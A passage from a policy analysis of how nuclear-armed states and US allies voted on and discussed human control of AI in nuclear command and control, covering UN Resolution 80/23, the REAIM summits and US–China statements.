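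This weakens the reason Russia gave for its vote in October 2025, which was that nuclear-armed states should lead discussion of AI in nuclear command. By April 2026 it had ruled out the most obvious existing group for that discussion. Russia could still talk to the United States alone, but New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, had expired in February, and Russia wanted any dialogue to take account of the whole strategic relationship.

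Russia has used the same reasoning on a subject unrelated to AI. It opposed the UN expert group on verifying disarmament, arguing that states should not design verification tools before they had a particular agreement to verify. It said it would not take part in the group and that the methods would have to be "renegotiated from scratch" in any future talks. Its resistance to Mexico's text therefore looks like part of a general reluctance to accept individual measures outside a larger settlement.

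Whether this is bargaining is less certain. A state that wanted to trade its agreement on human control would normally say what it wanted in return, but Russia's conditions are so broad that they could apply to any arms control proposal. Russia also published its own promise without getting anything for it. In the same national report, it lists notifications, emergency communication lines and other measures against nuclear war that it will continue to observe, so it is not making everything wait for better relations.

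Russia seems to want to decide for itself what human control means, which would also let it judge its own compliance. This explanation fits most of the evidence. Vorontsov called human control of weapons that use AI an important limitation, but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" and that direct control should not be the only option. He was not speaking about nuclear command in particular, but the same view would explain Russia's objection to undefined terms in October 2025, the loosely worded promise in its national report and its resistance to a shared commitment at the NPT conference.

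This makes Russia's position more consistent than its record of refusals suggests, but not much more reassuring. A short statement between nuclear-armed states, like the one China and the United States made in 2024, would avoid most of Russia's stated objections to process and let each side interpret it freely. Belousov did not propose such a statement in his speech on 5 May.

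## China: agreement with Washington, caution in larger forums

China has agreed with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has held back when larger groups of states asked for more. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the principle on 16 November 2024. Mexico quoted their affirmation a year later in the preamble of Resolution 80/23, and China abstained on the resolution. Russia, by contrast, has resisted shared wording of this kind wherever it came up.

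### The sentence agreed in Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) recounts that the officials met only once, in Geneva about six months later, although the meeting was supposed to be the first of several. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American export controls, which they thought were designed to hold back their AI industry.

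China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that it had also resisted making a public declaration about AI and nuclear weapons. In October, a Biden administration memorandum forbade US forces from using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. About three weeks later, at a Pacific summit in Lima, Xi agreed to a joint statement with Biden on keeping the use of nuclear weapons under human control.

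China has not explained why it changed its mind, but the timing may be part of the reason. Biden had two months left in office, and Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that Xi told him China was ready to work with the incoming Trump administration for a "smooth transition". A short statement of principle let China appear responsible just before a new president took over, without committing it to further talks.

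Both governments published the sentence on human control in nearly the same words, so they did not dispute what the leaders had said. They also agreed that they should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the sentence was an important statement about AI and "nuclear doctrine" and called human control "a good place to start", The Edge Singapore reported. He also said that neither government had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. Chinese officials have since treated the sentence as one example of China's general approach to AI rather than as a starting point. At the same meeting, Xi was more concerned with setting out four "red lines" for the United States, including Taiwan.

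The sentence commits neither country to much. It leaves out the steps that inform the decision, and the leaders only "affirmed the need" for human control, whereas the three-power pledge was a promise. The Lima text does not provide for checking compliance or for further meetings. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the affirmation was not a formal agreement.

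The Lima statement was new for China, which had previously spoken of human control over AI weapons in general but had avoided a public declaration about nuclear use. The statement also gave other governments something to quote, and Mexico quoted it within a year.

### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that China would refuse to talk about the size of its nuclear forces, but argued that the two leaders could make progress by comparing their views of how AI might cause nuclear escalation. Wang (2026), however, thought in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI at all.

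At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to open a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

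The leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect it. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

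China described the talks differently. In the Chinese account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase is close to the one Xi had used in September and applies to AI in general. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

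None of these accounts mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover a nuclear strike, since that is a major military operation, and it is wider than the Lima sentence because it also applies to conventional attacks. But a human can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it, and Bessent spoke at one point of humans being involved in decisions "that SI makes", which would mean the machine decides. He may have been speaking loosely in a television interview. The two governments could avoid the problem by writing the agreement down, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

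For now, the Lima sentence is more useful than the Shenzhen understanding. It is shorter and narrower, but both governments published it and it explicitly mentions nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding does show that Beijing was willing to discuss human control with an administration much less interested in shared rules than Biden's, which agreed to the Lima sentence. China's preference for dealing with Washington on this subject has therefore continued beyond Biden's presidency.

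### Three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits are a good second test because China accepted the first of their outcome texts and refused the next two.

| Summit | Outcome text | Nuclear weapons | Endorsing states | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Not mentioned | About 60 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Human control of all critical actions | 61 at the summit | Did not endorse |
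| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Not mentioned in Reuters' summary | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Did not endorse |

The 2023 Call to Action was modest. States agreed that military AI should comply with international law and that people should remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with it. They also recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage. China endorsed the text, although its representative told the summit that countries should not seek military dominance through AI and should work through the United Nations.

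The Seoul Blueprint of 2024 went further by including a paragraph on weapons of mass destruction. The paragraph begins with the danger that AI could help states or terrorists acquire such weapons. It then extends the three-power formula to every state, asking that people control and take part in each action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". It adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which made it easier for supporters of disarmament to sign.

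About 30 governments that had sent representatives to Seoul, including China's, did not endorse the Blueprint. When journalists asked about it, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry said China had explained its principles to the summit, and she referred them to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. She did not say what China disliked in the text.

Two months later in Lima, China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that the scope of the wording mattered, because the Blueprint also covered the warning and advice that come before a decision, while the Lima sentence did not. But the nuclear clause was a small part of a long document, and China could have refused the Blueprint for other reasons, such as its reluctance to let a summit outside the UN develop rules on military AI.

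That reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, since REAIM was already outside the UN in 2023. By 2024, its content had moved from general principles to more practical steps, and it looked as though REAIM could become a permanent source of standards.

The 2026 Pathways text was even more practical. Reuters described 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed it. Reuters did not mention a nuclear paragraph, though a short news story could have left one out. If the text had none, nuclear wording cannot explain China's second refusal, and the request to share information becomes a more likely reason. China does not appear to have explained its refusal. Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the text at first, and the United States also stayed out, so China's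 absence attracted less attention than it had in Seoul.

China has not endorsed the American-led Political Declaration either, but the final version had no nuclear clause, so this is weak evidence of China's position on human control of nuclear weapons.

### The explanation of vote on Resolution 80/23

China explained its abstention on Mexico's draft shortly after the committee voted on 31 October 2025, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate began by saying that the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks had "commendable elements", that China recognised the dangers of military AI, and that it had always ensured the safety, reliability and "controllability" of its nuclear weapons.

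He then objected that some paragraphs "unduly emphasize the security risk" of military AI. He also said the draft touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command, control and communications without adequately addressing the "legitimate concerns" of all parties, particularly the nuclear-weapon States. He gave these as China's reasons for abstaining on the whole text and on the two paragraphs put to separate votes.

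The second objection largely explains why China could abstain on a resolution that quoted its words. In Lima, China had spoken about a decision that a leader makes, whereas Mexico asked for human control and oversight of the entire command system and for published policies on how each state would do this. The Assembly presented the Lima sentence as a step towards these demands, but China had not agreed to go further.

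RSIS judges China's reasoning similar to that of the nuclear-weapon States that voted no, and the arguments are indeed similar. China's complaint about an excessive focus on risk resembles the one France made for the three Western powers, and its complaint about sensitivity resembles Russia's. But China drew a milder conclusion. It did not ask for a vote, urge others to oppose the text or call the subject premature. It also praised the draft's purpose, which none of the other four did in explaining their votes.

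Abstaining suited China's position in the UN, where it presents itself as a partner of developing countries, many of which supported Mexico. By voting against, China would have joined the United States in rejecting a text on nuclear risk, even though it usually complains that the United States causes most of that risk. This explanation is an inference from how China votes and speaks, since its delegate did not mention these considerations.

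His reasons do least to explain China's position on the agenda paragraph, which doesn't call on any state to reveal anything. China may have wanted to avoid a yearly discussion of its command system, but it did not feel strongly enough to vote against one.

### What China says it wants from AI rules

China's general statements on military AI are much more favorable to regulation than its record on nuclear texts. Two days before the vote, its foreign ministry published *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), in which China's disarmament ambassador told the First Committee that regulating military AI would help to build trust, protect strategic stability and prevent an arms race. He asked for a prudent and responsible approach, "human-centered" technology and rules that all countries write together, but did not mention nuclear command.

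The ambassador also warned against bloc confrontation and the "house rules of a few countries". He was talking about cyberspace, where China accuses Washington of using security as a pretext to suppress its rivals, so the phrase should not be read as China's verdict on REAIM. But he called for consultation among all states on military AI too, and a summit run by American allies could easily fall short of that. He also demanded an end to undue export controls. China had raised these controls in Geneva in 2024 as well, and its diplomats consistently link rules on AI to access to the technology.

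China supports the UN's disarmament bodies more openly than Russia or the United States does. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for the First Committee, the Conference on Disarmament and the Disarmament Commission to be "strengthened, not weakened". In another statement that month, the ministry supported a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". China neither opposed nor abstained on Resolution 80/58, which set up UN talks on military AI in general.

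China's abstention on Mexico's text is therefore hard to attribute to the forum. Mexico brought its draft to the First Committee, the body China wanted to strengthen, and invited every state to help write it. China's preference for the UN over Western summits may explain its refusals in Seoul and A Coruña, but its vote in New York needs an explanation related to nuclear weapons.

### No-first-use, large arsenals and secrecy

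That explanation begins in 1964, when China tested its first nuclear weapon and promised never to use one first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the promise in an October 2024 statement, along with a pledge not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The ministry added that China keeps its force at the minimum its security requires and does not station nuclear weapons abroad or extend a nuclear umbrella to allies.

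China wants the other nuclear-weapon States to make the same promise. The same month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a statement proposing that they sign a treaty on "mutual no-first-use", or make a political statement if a treaty was not possible. China had submitted a working paper on the idea to an NPT preparatory meeting that July. China says nuclear danger comes mainly from policies that allow first use and from the forces that support them. The United Nations' *Delegate Tells First Committee* summarises a Chinese speech that asked nuclear-weapon States to give up global missile defences and to stop placing intermediate-range missiles near one another. These requests are aimed chiefly at the United States, and a resolution on software in command systems does not address them.

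Explaining its vote against Japan's annual disarmament resolution in October 2025, China said that the states with the largest arsenals had a "special and priority" responsibility to cut them substantially before others joined in. UN Transcripts record that it objected in particular to a new phrase in the resolution about the "three" states with the largest arsenals. The phrase grouped China with the United States and Russia, which each have several times as many warheads. The Chinese delegate said that it would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its own duties.

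In the same speech China opposed two paragraphs on nuclear transparency. Only two states voted against the first and three against the second, according to Reaching Critical Will. The delegate argued that some countries wanted to turn transparency into a uniform standard, although nuclear forces differ in size, doctrine and circumstances, and that each state should decide for itself what to disclose.

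Shen had given a military reason for this a year earlier, when he said that the no-first-use policy requires "a certain level" of ambiguity (Zhang and Shao, 2024, *China not part of nuclear arms race, says envoy*). A country that intends only to retaliate needs some of its weapons to survive an attack, and a smaller force is easier to destroy if the enemy knows where its weapons are and how the force communicates. By this logic, China would be especially reluctant to describe its command system in public, because an attacker who disabled it could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles.

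A government could publish a one-page policy affirming human control without revealing a radar site, and the resolution left any further reporting voluntary. China did not say in October 2025 which part of the request went too far, and it did not use the word "transparency" in its explanation of vote. Its objection to discussing "sensitive" systems resembles its older objections to disclosure, but the link between them is an inference.

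In late November 2025, a few days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, China published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It restates China's positions on no-first-use and on the duties of the states with the largest arsenals. In the foreword, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI, outer space and cyberspace as "emerging" fields of security governance. This category is separate from nuclear disarmament, but Mexico's resolution joined the two.

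China was not among the states reported to have opposed human-control wording at the 2026 NPT conference. The early drafts went further than the Lima sentence by asking for human control of nuclear weapons "at all times". China may have been content with this, or it may have expected Russia to object and said nothing. It had more to gain from other parts of the drafts, which at one stage included a call to renounce first use that the United States resisted.

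### Keeping options open, or keeping secrets

This record can be read as hedging. China accepted a limit on the one step that no government wants to automate, but avoided limits on the steps where AI would help its forces most.

Changes in those forces make this plausible. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also described work on an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. Faster warning would help a country that planned to launch within minutes far more than one that planned to absorb an attack and retaliate days later, so engineers working on such a posture would have good reason to want AI that reads satellite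 and radar data.

Such a posture would also make the no-first-use promise depend on the warning system. If the software gave a false warning of an attack and Chinese leaders believed it, China would use nuclear weapons first while thinking it was keeping its promise. The Lima sentence would not prevent this. China therefore has a particular interest in reliable warning, and could have used Mexico's resolution to say so.

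The other reading is that China has behaved much as it always does. It prefers general principles to obligations to disclose, and it was resisting transparency long before anyone proposed putting AI into nuclear command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China* traces China's scepticism partly to its leaders never having had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into serious arms control. It also argues that Beijing would regard any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as arms control. The Lima sentence limited no capability, which would explain why China could accept it.

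The second reading overstates China's reluctance to accept obligations. China has proposed a binding treaty on no-first-use and says it would support one on autonomous weapons in the right conditions. A no-first-use treaty would constrain the United States more than China, and nobody could verify compliance, because it concerns what a leader intends to do. China also voted for the expert group on verifying disarmament, which Russia and the United States opposed. It abstained on two of the paragraphs because it wanted more weight given to step-by-step work and to the Conference on Disarmament. China has consistently refused outside scrutiny of its own forces while they are smaller than those of its rivals.

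With that correction, the preference for secrecy fits more of the evidence. It explains China's votes against the transparency language in Japan's resolution and its abstention on Mexico's, as well as its willingness to endorse the Call to Action in 2023 and agree to the sentence in Lima. Chinese diplomats' statements over several years also support this explanation, whereas no Chinese statement mentions a wish to keep AI in the warning system.

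The Seoul Blueprint is the main evidence that China wants to keep its choices about AI open, and not only to protect secrecy. The nuclear clause was broad, but states could meet it without disclosing how, so a state worried only about secrecy could have signed. China has not given its reasons, however, and may have disliked the forum. A state that keeps its command system secret also keeps its choices about AI open, whether or not it intends to.

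A proposal that separated Beijing's concern about secrecy from any reluctance to make commitments would reveal more than another resolution. Washington could offer to extend the Lima sentence to cover the warning and advice that reach a leader, without asking either country to publish anything or admit inspectors. If secrecy is Beijing's main concern, it would have little reason to refuse. A refusal would suggest that it wants to avoid any commitment on AI's role in warning and advice.

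## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: nuclear-armed states outside the NPT's recognised five

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, unlike China, have no part in drafting NPT conference wording on human control, and that wording would not commit them. In the General Assembly, India and Pakistan abstained on Resolution 80/23, and Israel and North Korea voted against it. India and Pakistan explained their abstentions and said that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes in the First Committee.

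### What the NPT and Resolution 80/23 ask of the four

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so they could join only by giving up their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, though some parties dispute whether it was valid.

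On 30 October 2025, Pakistan's delegate told the First Committee that the NPT was "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and that no conclusion of a review conference bound Pakistan, according to UN Transcripts. Pakistan could therefore have ignored the 2026 review conference if it had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons "at all times".

Resolution 80/23 reaches further, because its main demand applies to anyone with nuclear weapons. But its request to publish doctrine is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", and governments disagree about which states that term covers. India has called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state", according to The Wire's *India Committed to Nuclear Doctrine of No-First Use*. North Korea says its constitution gives it the same status. RSIS uses a similar term for all nine nuclear-armed states.

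Most NPT parties would refuse to do so in a UN text, since it could seem to grant the four a status the treaty denies them. Dawn reported that an earlier Assembly resolution told India, Pakistan and Israel to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons. On the day of the vote on Mexico's draft, the committee voted 140 to 3 to keep a paragraph in another resolution that called on Pakistan to join. Pakistan had described the call as unrealistic.

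If the request to publish covered the four, the Assembly would be treating them as equals of the recognised five. Mexico could have written "all states that possess nuclear weapons", which gives no state a formal status, although Israel does not admit to possessing any.

### India

India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025. Its delegate accepted that military AI raises ethical, legal and security concerns, and said India's position was that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the United Nations transcript. This position, like the sentence China and the United States agreed in Lima, does not cover the warning and advice that come before the decision.

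The delegate then gave three reasons for abstaining. The first was that AI in nuclear command was a very complex subject that needed more deliberation, partly because states lacked a common understanding of the concepts. The second was that AI might also improve nuclear command systems, and the third was that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

India's second reason was unusually direct in saying that the benefits of AI could extend to nuclear command itself. France, speaking for the three Western powers, had complained only that the text neglected the benefits of AI in general. India's statement does not mean it has a program under way. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, and describes the country's defence AI sector as at an early stage. It also argues that India should upgrade its command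 network so that it could still retaliate after an attack, and AI might help with that work.

The complaint about stigma is harder to apply to the resolution, which allows AI in command systems and praises its possible use in verifying disarmament. It best fits the paragraph on AI's "inherent" faults, on which India abstained. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) connects the complaint to a fear that talk of risk could hold back technology useful to developing countries. India's history may also matter, since foreign suppliers restricted nuclear exports to it for decades after its 1974 test. The delegate did not mention either point.

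India asked for more deliberation, but in a separate vote it abstained on the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, which would have provided an occasion to deliberate. Its comments on a different draft, about experts on verifying disarmament, suggest that it cared which forum discussed the subject. India wanted those experts to represent governments, work by consensus and answer to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to it, and any of them can block a decision there.

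India repeated its position in the same body on 24 February 2026. Ballawar quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as telling the conference that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026) adds that he presented a national framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These would be useful tests for a missile-warning model, but the framework covers military AI in general, and India has not said how it would apply to nuclear command.

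India has been wary of texts on military AI written outside the UN. It attended the first two REAIM summits without endorsing either outcome, and it has not joined the Political Declaration. Objections to nuclear wording cannot fully explain this, because neither the first REAIM text nor the final version of the declaration contained any. India voted for resolution 80/58, the UN's general resolution on military AI, but abstained on its first operative paragraph.

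India could fairly easily promise to leave the final decision on nuclear use to humans, because its doctrine already allows only a Political Council chaired by the Prime Minister to authorise it. A separate council of officials and commanders advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. This arrangement was meant to keep the decision with elected civilians, so letting a machine make it would violate the doctrine, just as letting a general make it would. India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need of faster warning, and Ballawar argues that too much automation would undermine this deliberate posture.

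He also reads the abstention as a protest that the resolution did not reflect the security concerns of all states, especially nuclear-armed ones outside the NPT. India may well feel this way. But its delegate objected to other drafts that day, saying India did not recognise certain obligations, and made no such objection to Mexico's draft.

India is more willing to let the UN General Assembly discuss nuclear accidents when it drafts the resolution. Its annual resolution, "Reducing nuclear danger", calls for steps to prevent accidental use, such as taking weapons off high alert. It asks the five nuclear-weapon States recognised by the NPT to take these steps, so the request does not apply to India.

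### Pakistan

Pakistan explained its abstention immediately after the voting ended on 31 October. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that AI created strategic risks, particularly in nuclear command, and that only humans should take decisions on nuclear use. But he said Pakistan had abstained because the resolution ignored dangers outside the command system and overlooked differences in what states publish about such systems.

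He also said that Pakistan had voted for the paragraphs on AI's technical faults and on the 2026 agenda. The official roll call shows a vote for the first but an abstention on the second. The delegation may have pressed the wrong button, and a prepared speech is probably the better guide to what it intended. If so, Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state that wanted the Assembly to keep the subject on its agenda.

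The views on military AI that Pakistan sent to the UN after Resolution 79/239 help explain its first reason for abstaining. Its main fear in that submission is that AI surveillance could give a state false confidence that it can find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. For example, if software sifts satellite and drone images and reports the position of every mobile launcher, a leader who trusts the report may be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other side, expecting this, may move its weapons or prepare to fire them sooner.

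The danger would remain even if people made every decision in that sequence. The surveillance software might also belong to a conventional force, outside what the Assembly would call nuclear command. Pakistan has a smaller conventional army than India and depends on its nuclear weapons surviving an attack, so it has good reason to think that Mexico's text left out what threatens it most.

Pakistan was willing to vote for a text that covered only part of a problem. The same day, it supported the group of experts on verification despite doubting that verification could achieve much without a treaty. Its objection to publishing doctrine may therefore have mattered more. A resolution that urges states to publish their doctrine puts pressure on those that prefer not to, even if reporting is voluntary.

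Pakistan has made more detailed proposals of its own than any other nuclear-armed state discussed so far. In 2023 it asked the Conference on Disarmament to add military AI to its agenda. It later suggested that the conference set up a group to negotiate measures, including:

- a commitment to keep human control, and not to replace human judgement, in decisions on nuclear use;
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems or to target them;
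- limits on deploying AI capabilities that could start pre-emptive strikes.

The first of these is close to what Pakistan declined to support in New York. The second would cover an attack on another state's command system, which Resolution 80/23 does not prohibit. In the false-alarm case described earlier, the model made a mistake. Pakistan also worries that an enemy might deliberately feed such a model bad data.

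The choice of forum explains some of the difference. Pakistan praised the Conference on Disarmament because it puts all militarily important states on an equal footing and protects their vital interests through consensus. Pakistan would help write the rules there and could veto them. But the conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s, and Pakistan has long resisted talks there on a treaty to end production of material for bombs. A critic could fairly say that Pakistan wants to move the subject to the forum least likely to produce an agreement.

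The rest of its submission weakens that criticism. Pakistan also proposed regular reports by the Secretary-General, guidelines from the UN Disarmament Commission and, in time, perhaps a UN register of military AI. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In September 2025 its defence minister told the Security Council that international law must fully govern military AI, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025). In committee Pakistan voted for Resolution 80/58 as a whole.

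Pakistan sees some value in initiatives outside the UN but warns that they lack universal membership and could produce conflicting rules. It has not joined the Political Declaration, but it appears to have endorsed the 2024 REAIM Blueprint. That would make it the only one of these four states to accept, at least in a voluntary text, that people should control every action critical to a nuclear decision.

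On nuclear texts that don't concern AI, Pakistan is much more guarded. It votes against references to universal membership of the NPT, opposes the TPNW, and abstains on resolutions about the humanitarian effects of nuclear war because it thinks they disregard states that rely on deterrence. Pakistan could have made similar complaints about Mexico's draft, which repeatedly called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, but it made none. This suggests that it would have accepted a disarmament text on this subject if the AI provisions had suited it better.

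### How far India and Pakistan answer each other

| Question | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on nuclear use? | Humans would decide | Only humans should decide |
| AI in nuclear command | Raises questions, but could improve it | A strategic risk |
| Main complaint about Mexico's draft | Unsettled concepts and stigma | Too narrow, and careless of secrecy |
| Paragraph on AI's technical faults | Abstained | Voted yes |
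| Resolution 80/58 in committee | Voted yes | Voted yes |

Neither India nor Pakistan named the other when explaining its vote on Mexico's draft, but Pakistan clearly meant India. It spoke of "regions where nuclear weapons exist", and in the same speech it accused the sponsor of "Reducing nuclear danger", which is India, of expanding its arsenal and raising the readiness of its forces. Pakistan's proposed limits on AI for pre-emptive strikes would mainly constrain the side with more satellites, drones and long-range missiles.

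India's remarks do not answer these worries, because they addressed AI inside nuclear command but not surveillance or conventional strikes. India's warning against stigmatising a technology could serve as a reply to Pakistan's proposals, but India did not present it as one. The Observer Research Foundation argues that India must keep pace with both China and Pakistan, citing a border clash with China in 2020 and a four-day crisis with Pakistan in 2025. A limit that satisfied Pakistan would leave India at a disadvantage against China unless China accepted it too.

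India and Pakistan are close enough on human control to agree. A joint statement like the one from Lima would only repeat what each has already said in public. Yet neither seems to have offered the other an agreement on AI. The closest either has come is Pakistan's suggestion that the Disarmament Commission write guidelines for regional confidence-building measures, but India has long resisted Pakistani proposals that treat South Asia as a separate region for arms control.

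India and Pakistan have older agreements they could build on. In a 1988 pact they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. They also notify each other of ballistic missile tests and have an agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. They could extend the 1988 pact to cover interference with command systems, including by AI, which would turn Pakistan's second proposal into a bilateral promise. Each would have to decide how much to reveal about what it wanted protected, because a list of command centres is far more sensitive than a list of reactors.

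Such measures would have practical value even if neither country used AI in its warning system. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India blamed a maintenance error, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Software trained to recognise an attack might have correctly classified the missile as a single stray, or might have wrongly reported the start of a strike, and Pakistan would have had only a few minutes to check.

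### Israel

Israel voted against Resolution 80/23 and against both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. Reaching Critical Will does not list Israel among the governments that explained their votes on the draft. When Israel spoke on 3 November, it discussed a treaty on material for nuclear bombs and the ban on nuclear tests.

The usual explanation for Israel's silence is that it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. A promise to keep them under human control would confirm that they exist, as would a published nuclear doctrine or an explanation of vote that described how Israel manages its command system.

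This policy explains Israel's silence better than its vote. Israel could have voted yes without implying that it had nuclear weapons, since states without them, such as Malta and Ireland, also voted yes. An abstention would have drawn even less attention. Israel probably had another reason for voting no, and its other statements offer some clues, though none of them concerns AI in nuclear command.

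One possible reason is Israel's view that limits on nuclear material belong in a regional settlement, for which conditions are far from ready. Another is its dislike of references to the NPT, which it called extraneous in the resolution on nuclear testing. Israel may also have expected its opponents to use Mexico's agenda item against it. Shortly before Israel spoke on 3 November, Iran praised the draft as a step towards transparency about nuclear arsenals and, in the same speech, called Israel the only state in the region with nuclear weapons. An annual debate would give Iran another opportunity to repeat that statement.

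Israel's position on military AI in general suggests a wider reluctance about UN rules. It voted against Resolution 80/58 as a whole, but on ten of the paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, it abstained on eight, supported one and opposed one, according to the UN's published roll call. It seems to have objected more to the text as a whole than to the individual provisions.

Israel attended the first REAIM summit in 2023 but did not endorse its Call to Action. It did endorse the Political Declaration, a set of voluntary standards for military AI led by its closest ally, the United States. By then the declaration no longer contained the nuclear clause that Israel would have found awkward. Because Israel refuses to discuss having nuclear weapons, it is impossible to tell whether it would accept a commitment about them, whoever proposed it.

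### North Korea

North Korea also voted no without explaining why. It had addressed the committee on 30 October, but only to reject paragraphs in three other drafts that criticised its nuclear program. Its delegate called North Korea's status as a nuclear-weapon State irreversible and said that no committee resolution should question its "sovereign entitlement" to the weapons. A government that holds this view might oppose any UN demand about how it manages its nuclear weapons, although the delegate did not apply the argument to AI.

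A nuclear policy law that North Korea's parliament adopted in September 2022 is a more specific reason to suspect a conflict. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The purpose is to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war, since killing him would not disarm the country if his death itself set off a nuclear strike.

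"Automatically" in the law may mean only that officers must follow standing orders to launch the missiles, without waiting for a new one. The law does not say that a computer would launch them. Many armed forces have considered such arrangements, because a leader who alone can order retaliation is an obvious target. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built an equivalent of Russia's Perimeter system, let alone one that uses AI.

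Even with officers in charge, somebody has to judge whether the law's condition has been met. A power failure, a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a headquarters could all look like an attack on the command system, and the officers might be unable to reach Kim. If North Korea left that judgement to software, the software would in effect start the launch. Resolution 80/23 demands human control of the whole system, which would clearly forbid this. North Korea would have had a reason to vote against that demand even if it had no such software, because the resolution raises questions about what "automatically" means.

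This is an inference, and the votes only partly support it. North Korea abstained on the two paragraphs put to separate votes rather than voting against them, so it probably objected to something else in the text, perhaps the demand for human control or the repeated calls for disarmament. It also voted against Resolution 80/58, which is not about nuclear command, so the 2022 law cannot fully explain its attitude to UN texts on military AI. It has joined neither the REAIM texts nor the Political Declaration.

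The law also exposes a problem with the wording, because Kim could claim that he exercised human control when he approved the plan, perhaps years before anyone carried it out. The Lima sentence does not say when a human must decide. The three-power pledge is harder to satisfy this way, because it requires people to take part in carrying out a decision as well as making it, but officers following standing orders would meet that requirement too. Only a text that required a decision by someone who knew the circumstances at the time of the strike would clearly exclude a strike ordered in advance.

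## US allies: why most abstained

Of the 32 non-nuclear countries under American extended deterrence (29 in NATO, plus Japan, South Korea and Australia), 31 abstained on Mexico's draft in the First Committee and Australia voted yes. The abstentions are harder to explain than the votes of the nuclear-armed states. The allies have no launch procedures to change, and most had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons in another text.

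### What the allies had already accepted

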